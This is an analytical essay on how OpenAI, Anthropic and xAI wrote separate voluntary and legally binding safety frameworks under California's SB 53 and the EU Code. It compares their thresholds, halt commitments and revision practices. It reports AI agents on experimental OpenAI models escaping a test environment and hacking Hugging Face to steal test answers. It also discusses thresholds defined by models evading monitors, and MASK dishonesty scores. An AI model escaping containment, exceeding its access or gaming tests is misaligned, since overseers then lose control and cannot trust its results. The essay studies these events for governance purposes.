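OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report that accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that the model lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

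Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The case supports the premise about proof. The threshold was clear enough for Altman to announce that the model had crossed it, and the company's defense relied on the policy being unclear about what crossing it required. If the Attorney General sued for failure to comply, the state would have to persuade a court that high cyber risk alone triggered the safeguards. Good faith could protect OpenAI from liability for its statements about compliance, but not for failing to comply.

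OpenAI published that version of the framework in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, so the case does not show that liability caused the ambiguity.

California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different matter. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the hack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

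*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the hack.

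The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because unfair competition law covers business conduct that violates other statutes. The older laws also let the state sue over a company's general assurances. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet missed signs that its agents had escaped.

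If the court accepts that claim, vague wording will look less safe than it does under the liability argument. The state does not need a numerical threshold to show that a promise of constant oversight was misleading. A company that replaced its numbers with reassuring general statements would reduce its legal risk under SB 53 but might increase it under the other laws. Wording such as "appropriate safeguards" would probably be safer than either numbers or reassuring statements, because it asserts so little.

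The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, incidents at AI laboratories had become the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). As of early December 2026, neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a developer for breaking its own safety framework.

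### How content rules and active regulators change the incentive

A law that sets minimum content for safety policies makes vagueness a legal risk. If it requires a measurable threshold, a lawyer can't protect the company by deleting the number. The earlier draft of SB 53 that required developers to state their capability thresholds would have been a step toward such a law.

A company could still protect itself by setting a threshold too high to be triggered, so a rule about what a policy must contain also needs some check on how high the threshold is set, such as the justification that the EU Code requires.

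Anthropic has argued that federal law should not lock in technical approaches that may stop making sense. This is a good reason not to write a particular set of hacking challenges into a statute, since new models could make those challenges useless within months. The argument is weaker against the EU Code, which requires a measurable tier but lets the company choose the measure.

Some companies may come to want stricter rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that a stricter law might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors.

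More enforcement could make safety policies vaguer if the law doesn't specify what they must contain. If the Attorney General sued companies that missed their published numbers but not those that had published none, other companies would have a reason to delete theirs.

A regulator can avoid this by making vague policies more work to defend. The European Commission warns in its guidelines, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. The Office could treat a vague framework the same way and ask for the evidence behind each use of "appropriate". That would take a lot of work, and the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

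Courts often read ambiguous wording in a contract against the party that wrote it, but it is unclear whether a Californian court would do the same with a safety framework. If it did, OpenAI would have hurt its defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by calling its own wording ambiguous, and companies would have a reason to clarify their policies before each release.

A company can also limit its liability by keeping the precise promise but publishing it in a voluntary policy, separate from the framework the law requires. SB 53's rule on false statements would still apply, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. But if the company meant the promise when it made it and dropped it later, the promise was probably not a false statement, and the duty to comply with the framework would not cover it.

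## Separate compliance documents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two safety policies, one to comply with the law and one adopted voluntarily. Anthropic did this first. In December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

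OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its voluntary Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties.

| | Compliance document | Voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) |
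| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (version 2, July 2026) | Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) |
| SB 53's duty to follow the framework | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Applies | Applies |
| EU Code | Both companies use it towards their duties | No direct role |

These are the latest versions in a collection of safety policies Zhu assembled around September 2026. Anthropic has also named New York's RAISE Act among the laws it addresses through documents such as its compliance framework.

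California's Attorney General could argue that SB 53 binds OpenAI to both of its documents. OpenAI writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", and its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves releases. But OpenAI also states that the Frontier Governance Framework "is our Frontier AI Framework" under SB 53, and a reference to one appendix is weak support for enforcing the rest of the Preparedness Framework.

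### OpenAI's thresholds in both documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. The compliance document uses three tiers. Tier 1 covers models with limited dangerous abilities, while Tiers 2 and 3 correspond to High and Critical. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for loss of control, so the table uses the nearest equivalent, AI self-improvement.

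| Threshold | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High or Tier 2 | Helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Same |
| Biology, Critical or Tier 3 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment | Same |
| Cyber, High or Tier 2 | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets | Same, but the model must give substantial help to small organisations |
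| Cyber, Critical or Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Same |
| Loss of control, High or Tier 2 | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks, and reliably evades detection |
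| Loss of control, Critical or Tier 3 | Outperforms human AI researchers, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can evade human control without monitors reliably noticing |

The biology thresholds were kept almost word for word, including the comparison with 2021, which would have been easy to cut. This suggests that legal drafting does not always remove detail.

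The added condition slightly narrows the Tier 2 cyber threshold. A model that helped only large, well-funded hacking groups would count as High under the voluntary policy but might not reach Tier 2. OpenAI may have intended the condition as a clarification.

The loss-of-control thresholds differ much more. The voluntary Preparedness Framework illustrates its fivefold speed-up with a jump like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, completed in about four weeks. An outsider with access to OpenAI's records could check whether this had happened. The compliance document contains no number for this risk, and its tiers seem to require deception as well as ability. If OpenAI's systems produced a new generation of models every four weeks for six months and never hid anything from their monitors, they would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI could argue that they had not reached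 Tier 3.

In OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards is a "Research Category", which has a suggested response but no High or Critical level. The compliance document, by contrast, includes deception and evasion in its tiers. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

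OpenAI was already using some of the compliance document's vague language before California enacted SB 53. The sentence about "holistic judgment" comes almost unchanged from the company's earlier Preparedness Framework. In both documents, OpenAI also says it sets test scores in advance that would indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, but it does not give the scores. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", though an outsider could not apply them using only the published text.

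Copying the thresholds created a different problem, because OpenAI uses thresholds it wrote for very large disasters to detect much smaller ones. The Preparedness Framework focuses on harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The compliance document uses a definition closer to SB 53's, which includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model might help criminals cause $2 billion in damage by attacking poorly defended companies, but be unable to automate attacks on the better-defended targets in Tier 2.

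### What OpenAI must do when a model crosses a threshold

The two documents differ most in the consequences they attach to risk levels. The Preparedness Framework sets specific requirements for each threshold, while the compliance document has one general procedure for all tiers.

| Situation | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a High or Tier 2 model | Safeguards that meet OpenAI's "High standard" | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
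| Using a model with High cyber ability widely inside OpenAI | Safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself | No specific requirement |
| Developing a Critical or Tier 3 model | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard" | OpenAI may approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| A rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, under conditions | No provision |

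The Preparedness Framework includes a duty to halt for biology, cyber and self-improvement, but the compliance document does not. The closest sentence in the compliance document says that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI would withhold approval if the risk were unacceptable, but it does not say that training must stop at Tier 3.

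Suppose a model in training learns to break into well-defended power stations without human help. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing the model until it has worked out what safeguards the model needs. Under the compliance document, OpenAI could keep training the model if it judged that existing safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable.

OpenAI's promise to halt work is limited because it ends when the company has "specified" the safeguards, which in principle could take a day. But the Preparedness Framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while OpenAI develops a Critical model, so a written standard would not be enough by itself to resume work.

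The EU Code partly fills the gap because signatories promise to continue development only if they find the risk acceptable. California has no comparable rule. If OpenAI broke its promise to halt, the Attorney General would have no clear sentence in the SB 53 framework to enforce.

The gap also affects complaints like the Midas Project's about GPT-5.3-Codex, which relied on the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI had no separate compliance document at the time. The framework's table attaches no conditions to the safeguards it lists for models with High cyber ability. But the neighbouring column describes the risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so each side could cite part of the same table. OpenAI's later compliance document omits both the specific requirement and the qualifying phrase, so a similar complaint about a model released in June would have much less to rely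 on under SB 53.

This pattern fits the way a crosswalk can weaken a policy. OpenAI carried over most of its thresholds, which SB 53 requires a company to describe, but left out the halt at a particular capability, which no law specifically requires. Competition is an unlikely explanation because it would have affected both documents.

Fear of liability could also explain the missing halt, but it explains the last row of the table less well. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it. It must also stay more protective than the rival. A lawyer trying to preserve OpenAI's freedom might have kept that clause. Its absence from the compliance document suggests that OpenAI was selecting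 what the laws required, although the term "appropriate" safeguards may already have given the company enough flexibility.

### Manipulation, outside experts and control over revisions

The EU Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's compliance document has none. Its entry on manipulation refers to "this risk tier" without defining one. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

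There is a reasonable case for this, because an influence operation may involve thousands of accounts that each ask a model for harmless-looking text, and a test of the model alone would not reveal the campaign. That is a reason to add monitoring, but it is still unclear how OpenAI would meet the Code's requirement for tiers. The document is only a summary for European purposes, so the fuller framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office might contain tiers. The Code has at least brought the subject back into OpenAI's policies, after the company removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

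The compliance document has a section on nuclear and radiological weapons but also sets no tiers for them. OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that anyone building one would need materials and equipment that are very hard to obtain.

OpenAI writes in the compliance document that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. The Preparedness Framework is slightly firmer, in that OpenAI "will" work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. The practical difference is small because OpenAI decides whether the condition applies. Both versions are looser than the EU Code's rule on independent evaluators.

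OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions to the compliance document and decides which updates it needs. Safety leaders, the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and other executives can propose changes. OpenAI presents material updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance with the EU Code. It also promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. By contrast, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, oversees the Preparedness Framework.

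Lawyers reasonably manage legal filings, but this means a safety team that wanted to move the halt promise into the binding document would have to go through the department whose job is to limit the company's legal exposure.

### How OpenAI applied its promise to halt

Soon after this promise, in July 2026, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several safety experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

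OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. The founder of the Midas Project thought they were, but acknowledged the wording left room for dispute. The threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI copied that phrase into Tier 3 of its compliance document.

The question came up again on 7 August about Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the hack. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability. It promised isolated test environments, stronger protection of the model's weights and monitoring of Astra's actions. It also said it was "pausing internal activities involving Astra" that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements.

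The pause is narrower than a halt to development. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, or that the new controls were the standard its policy required it to specify. A critic could argue that the company should have stopped all development first. The Preparedness Framework does not require OpenAI to publish its Critical standard, so outsiders have no agreed text to judge the pause against.

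Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that by 18 August OpenAI had also paused some frontier training that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented the new safeguards as a guide to how fast development should proceed.

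On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical cyber threshold, the first to do so. In its April 2025 policy, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training of this kind. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

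The voluntary threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company paused work and accepted higher computing costs, though pressure after the Hugging Face hack probably contributed. But OpenAI decided how much of the promise to carry out, and it can rewrite the promise without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires for material changes to the compliance document.

### How Anthropic's compliance document has changed

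Anthropic's compliance document has tended to follow its voluntary policy. The table compares the four versions in the compliance document's changelog, which Zhu reprints, with recent changes to the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It uses Zhu's dates and Anthropic's published version history for that policy.

| Compliance document | Main change | Earlier change to the Responsible Scaling Policy |
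|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 19 December 2025 | First publication | None listed |
| Version 1.1, 2 March 2026 | Revised tiers for all four risk categories and added "nascent" tiers for manipulation | Complete rewrite on 24 February |
| Version 1.2, 8 June 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons | Clarified the research threshold on 2 April and revised the weapons threshold on 26 May |
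| Version 2, 24 July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again | Version 3.4 on 8 July |

The July entry is the clearest evidence that changes to the compliance document followed changes to the voluntary policy. Anthropic says it changed the threshold "to align with updates to" the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had revised 16 days earlier. In the spring, Anthropic had also changed the weapons threshold in the voluntary policy first and in the compliance document 13 days later, giving nearly the same reason both times.

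This counts against the idea that compliance documents gradually reduce voluntary policies to the legal minimum. But Anthropic's staff knew by then that thresholds in the voluntary policy would probably soon appear in a binding document, so legal concerns could have influenced a change before either version came out.

The changelog also leaves unclear whether the thresholds became stricter, because "to better track the threat model of concern" could describe a lower threshold, a higher one or a correction. Anthropic explained its April clarification of the voluntary policy's research threshold in more detail. The earlier wording described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning.

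Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power. The clarified threshold is therefore probably harder to reach than it would be under the alternative reading, but more definite. Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

The compliance document follows the voluntary policy so closely that it does little to keep Anthropic's thresholds from changing. If Anthropic voluntarily changed a threshold, the new version could become binding within weeks, whether it was stricter or looser. Until then, Anthropic would have two definitions in force, and SB 53 would require it to comply with the older one.

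### Risks that only the compliance document covers

The compliance document also covers risks for which the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold. Anthropic says the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. The compliance document adds cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic also studies cybersecurity outside the policy, but only the compliance document has tiers for it.

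The manipulation tiers are the best evidence that a law led Anthropic to add a threshold. The company did not list manipulation among the risks covered when it introduced the document in December 2025, but added the tiers in March 2026. No American state law in force or about to take effect requires them, so the EU Code is the likely cause. The word "nascent" suggests that the tiers are still rough, but OpenAI's compliance document, published almost three months later, has none for manipulation. Both companies had signed the Code, so the legal requirement alone does not explain what either wrote.

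### Moving a promise and losing its earlier versions

One security commitment lost detail as it gained legal force. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required the company to plan security audits once a model needed stronger protection. Anthropic expected these plans to include independent checks of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its security controls, and periodic tests by well-known outside experts. It removed this passage when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

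Zhu found the nearest surviving text in the compliance document. It states that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and that independent reviewers examine them. It also lists measures such as penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a company's systems. The new passage is easier for California to enforce because it belongs to the SB 53 framework, but it no longer requires sample audits or specifies the testers' qualifications. Anthropic did not mention the move in its account of the rewrite.

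Zhu's comparison uses the July 2026 version of the compliance document because Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from its public portal. Readers can see Anthropic's description of each change, but they cannot compare the old and new wording. This is a particular problem for the March 2026 revision, which changed the tiers for all four risk categories, because Anthropic described the result in two sentences.

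Suppose someone suspects that Anthropic broke its framework when it released a model in April 2026, while version 1.1 was in force. The Attorney General could demand a copy of that version, but an employee's lawyer, a journalist or a watchdog would have to rely on a later version and a short changelog.

The public can track changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy more easily than changes to the compliance document it must follow. Anthropic still publishes all the main versions of the voluntary policy. It has also released redlines, which mark every change to the text, for each revision since version 2.2 except the large rewrite in February 2026.

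### The case for and against two documents

The argument for separate documents is that lawyers would have reason to remove the strictest promises from a single binding one. A separate voluntary policy lets safety teams publish ambitious rules and revise them as they learn. It may also influence later laws. Anthropic argues that the principles behind such policies helped shape the rules in California, New York and the EU. If companies had published only what the law required, legislators would have had fewer examples to draw on.

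The argument against separate documents is that they let a company choose which of its promises the state can enforce. The founder of the Midas Project told Nolan in February that SB 53 already requires little, because a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes as long as it follows the plan and communicates honestly about it. With two documents, a company can put its minimum commitments in the enforceable plan and still earn public trust from the stronger one.

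Which argument is better depends on what companies would do if they had only one document. Suppose ten companies have promised to halt development of a very dangerous model. If the promise had to be binding, lawyers at eight companies would delete it, and the other two companies would obey it. With separate documents, all ten would leave the promise in and five would honour it, so separation would produce five halts instead of two. But if lawyers at only three companies would delete a binding promise, a single document would produce seven halts.

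Nobody knows the real numbers, but OpenAI's documents give some evidence about both. OpenAI left the halt out of its binding document. It would probably have been less willing to delete the promise altogether, because it could leave the halt out of that document and still keep it in its voluntary policy. The omission still shows that OpenAI did not choose to make the halt enforceable. The promise also stayed in the voluntary policy for at least eight months after SB 53 took effect, which supports the case for separation.

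The record on honouring voluntary promises is mixed. OpenAI has sometimes applied its thresholds cautiously. It said in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which describes the model's safety testing, that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Its response to Astra was also cautious, though narrower than its policy's wording suggested. However, the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a consistent pattern of commitments giving way when they conflict with releasing a model.

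Anthropic's experience gives less support to the idea that a separate compliance document protects ambitious promises. In February 2026, about two months after creating its compliance document, Anthropic dropped the strongest promise in its voluntary policy, a unilateral commitment to pause. SB 53 probably did not require the explanation Anthropic published, because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

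Anthropic has some ways to enforce its voluntary policy internally. Employees can report possible violations anonymously. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose board members, can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. These checks could reveal a violation before a regulator learned of it. But they give outsiders no legal remedy, and they cannot be used to enforce a commitment after Anthropic has removed it from the policy.

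The separation will matter more when Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028. If OpenAI uses its current compliance document as its framework in Illinois, an auditor could find the company compliant even if it had ignored the halt promise in its Preparedness Framework.

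## How xAI's numerical limits gave way to legal wording

OpenAI and Anthropic can keep a strict promise in a voluntary policy that SB 53 probably doesn't require them to follow. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has only one safety policy, so its numerical limits probably became binding when SB 53 took effect. xAI kept the limits in the version it wrote for California but dropped them six months later in a version modelled on the EU Code.

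xAI now trades as SpaceXSI, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), but every version of its policy uses the old name. The earliest version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), came out in February 2025 and covered only future models. xAI promised to update it within three months but took six.

### What the two limits measured

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It appeared 18 days after duties under the EU Code began and before California enacted SB 53, and it mentions neither.

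One condition, on biological and chemical weapons, was that a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. These came from a set of harmless and restricted questions that xAI had worked on with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The policy did not specify whether testers would use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model that answered a random 4% of restricted questions would also meet the limit, yet someone who asked it 20 of them would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer.

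The other condition used MASK, a public test of whether pressure makes a model contradict its own neutral answers. In one example, the tester has the model play a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the same question neutrally. If the model tells the tourist yes but the tester no, its answer to the tourist counts as a lie.

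xAI required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model could pass by lying 49% of the time and dodging every other question.

The limit on restricted questions measures how well the safeguards work, and the limit on MASK measures a tendency to deceive, so neither is a threshold for a dangerous capability. The policy came closest to one in its passage on hacking. There, xAI explained that it relied on its basic refusal policy because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional, but it did not commit to any particular step if a model passed that level.

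### The version for SB 53

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December 2025, declared that the company's policy complied with SB 53, which took effect two days later. The framework kept both limits word for word, along with four named benchmarks for biological knowledge and hacking.

Most of the additions match subjects on SB 53's list. They include encryption of model weights, a review of risks such as "oversight evasion" before extensive use inside the company, and ways of detecting critical incidents. xAI seems to have compared its policy with that list, added what was missing, and left the rest unchanged.

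xAI's August policy focused on requests that risked more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The December policy replaces this definition with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

The new definition has a lower casualty threshold, but it probably excludes cyberattacks directed by people. The August definition would have covered a terrorist using Grok to help black out a city, but the December one probably doesn't. The practical effect may be small, since xAI still promised heightened safeguards against requests that could lead to major cyberattacks.

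### The version for the EU Code

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Its footnotes credit the EU Code for its terminology and its four main areas of risk. It doesn't mention SB 53, but it has the same title as the December policy and appears to replace it.

The June policy drops both numerical limits, the named benchmarks, and the list of steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that Grok should not help with. xAI instead promises to apply "a systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk, "incorporating a margin of security", but does not publish the criteria. A safety margin means little without a limit to subtract it from. If the limit were 5%, a margin of one percentage point would require a model to stay below 4%, but the policy gives neither the limit nor the size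 of the margin.

The table applies the four-part test of a threshold to each version.

| Part | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No level of dangerous ability, but a list of weapons-related steps that models should not help with | Same | Four areas of risk and a reference to "risk tiers", with no tiers defined |
| Test | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions; lies on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions | Same | Unnamed benchmarks and unpublished criteria |
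| Consequence | The limits are criteria for release, but xAI specifies no action if a model misses them | Same, with a review of test results before release | No development, release or use unless xAI finds the risks acceptable |
| Discretion | The benefits of a release may outweigh the risk a benchmark shows | Same | No clause on benefits, but the final decision reflects "an overall judgment" |

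Suppose a new model answers 1 in 10 restricted questions and lies on 60% of the MASK questions. Anyone who saw those results would know that the model exceeded both limits in the December policy, and xAI would have had to hold it back or argue publicly that the benefits outweighed the risks. They could not tell from the same results whether the model passed under the June policy.

The June policy is stricter, however, about what xAI must do after finding an unacceptable risk. If xAI concludes that a model still in training poses such a risk, it may continue training only after it has made the risk acceptable. The December limits would not have stopped the training because they applied only to release.

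xAI also removed the clause that let benefits outweigh risks. On paper this reduces its discretion. But a company that decides privately what counts as acceptable has little need for an override.

xAI also made a less visible change to when Grok applies its strongest safeguards. In December, the trigger was a request that posed "a foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of contributing to mass violence or weapons of mass destruction. In June, it became a request that demonstrates an intent to develop, use or spread such weapons. A request for ways to make a virus more transmissible, with no reason given, fits the old trigger better than the new one.

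### Wording shared with OpenAI

xAI's June policy closely resembles the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published a month earlier. Two consecutive sentences about residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, are identical in both documents. They run to 53 words. The table sets shorter passages side by side.

| Subject | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | Identical |
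| Evidence beyond the main tests | "human expert red-teaming, expert consultations, and resource-intensive third party evaluations" | "human expert red-teaming" |
| Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold | "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" |
| Smaller tests between full assessments | "lighter-touch model evaluations at appropriate trigger points" | "smaller-scale model evaluations at appropriate trigger points" |
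| Governance | "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" | Identical |

Both companies were writing for the EU Code, so some overlap is natural. For example, xAI's promise to "only proceed" if the risks are acceptable comes from the Code. But OpenAI had used almost the same words as xAI's sentence about judgment in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the Code was final. xAI's drafters probably worked from OpenAI's text, or from a template that drew on it. Public templates for such policies exist, including one from METR.

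xAI's policy borrows OpenAI's sentence about reviewing risk tiers but leaves out the tables that define them, so readers can't tell what tiers xAI reviews. Its list of extra evidence also omits the expert consultations and outside evaluations in OpenAI's list.

xAI's governance section ends after the two sentences it shares with OpenAI's, which goes on to name the companies responsible for complying with each law and the board that oversees risk in Europe. xAI's December version required its "risk owners", the staff responsible for particular risks, to audit periodically whether the company was following its policy. The June version keeps the risk owners but drops the audits.

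When companies borrow general wording from each other, that wording also becomes easier to defend under the EU Code's state-of-the-art requirement, because each company that adopts a sentence helps make it accepted practice.

### How much protection the limits gave

Critics had dismissed the MASK limit long before xAI removed it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post published on the AI Lab Watch blog soon after the August policy, argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The test measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it towards a particular answer. A model with harmful goals of its own could recognise the test and answer honestly. The post also argued that a 50% limit would be far too high even if the test were relevant.

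About a week after publishing the August policy, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model and its first release to exceed the limit. The model card, the company's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, listed a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The August policy made no exception for either reason, though xAI could have pointed to the policy's clause on benefits.

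The release shows how weak the limit was, but also why a published number is useful. Anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and see that xAI had not kept to its policy. The limit was still voluntary then, but if xAI had done the same in February 2026, California could have built a case from two of the company's own documents. Under the June policy, the state would have to argue about whether the risk was acceptable.

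The limit on restricted questions was more closely tied to a real danger, help with biological and chemical weapons. But outsiders could not check whether xAI met it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April while the December policy was in force, gives no score on the restricted questions. It reports only that an input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. On MASK, the card gives a dishonesty rate of 27%, down from 43% for Grok 4.

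That card also includes a test that the limits did not cover. On practical virology, Grok 4.20 scored 54%, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI added filters in response, but no score on that test would have required it to act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, concluded that xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected them to decisions about releases. That is slightly harsh, since xAI called the limits criteria for deployment, but its policy didn't specify what would happen if a model missed them.

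xAI still runs similar tests. The contents pages of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, both for models released after the June policy took effect, list a test called "MASK-Rectified" and another on refusing requests about weapons. The public has therefore lost the standard for judging the results, not the testing itself.

### What the June policy added

The June policy covers harmful manipulation, which the earlier versions did not. xAI had already tested Grok 4.20 for it, using a game in which the model tries to trick another model into saying a codeword. The policy lists manipulation among its four main areas of risk, but it has separate sections only for the other three. It doesn't commit xAI to any particular test or safeguard for manipulation.

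xAI also promised to keep a documented security goal that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal covers insiders and state-sponsored groups, and the Code's minimum does not include the latter. But xAI dropped its earlier claim that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker other than a state from stealing critical information about its models. It now describes its standards as "appropriate". The new goal is more ambitious than the old claim, but xAI no longer tells readers whether its defences meet any particular standard.

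The passage on hacking became more realistic. xAI had previously relied on basic refusals because its models were weaker than a human professional. In the later version, it acknowledged that frontier models can already give attackers "meaningful uplift" and listed filters and monitoring among its defences. Some companies use meaningful uplift as the threshold for stronger safeguards, but xAI uses the term to describe current models and attaches no particular consequence to it.

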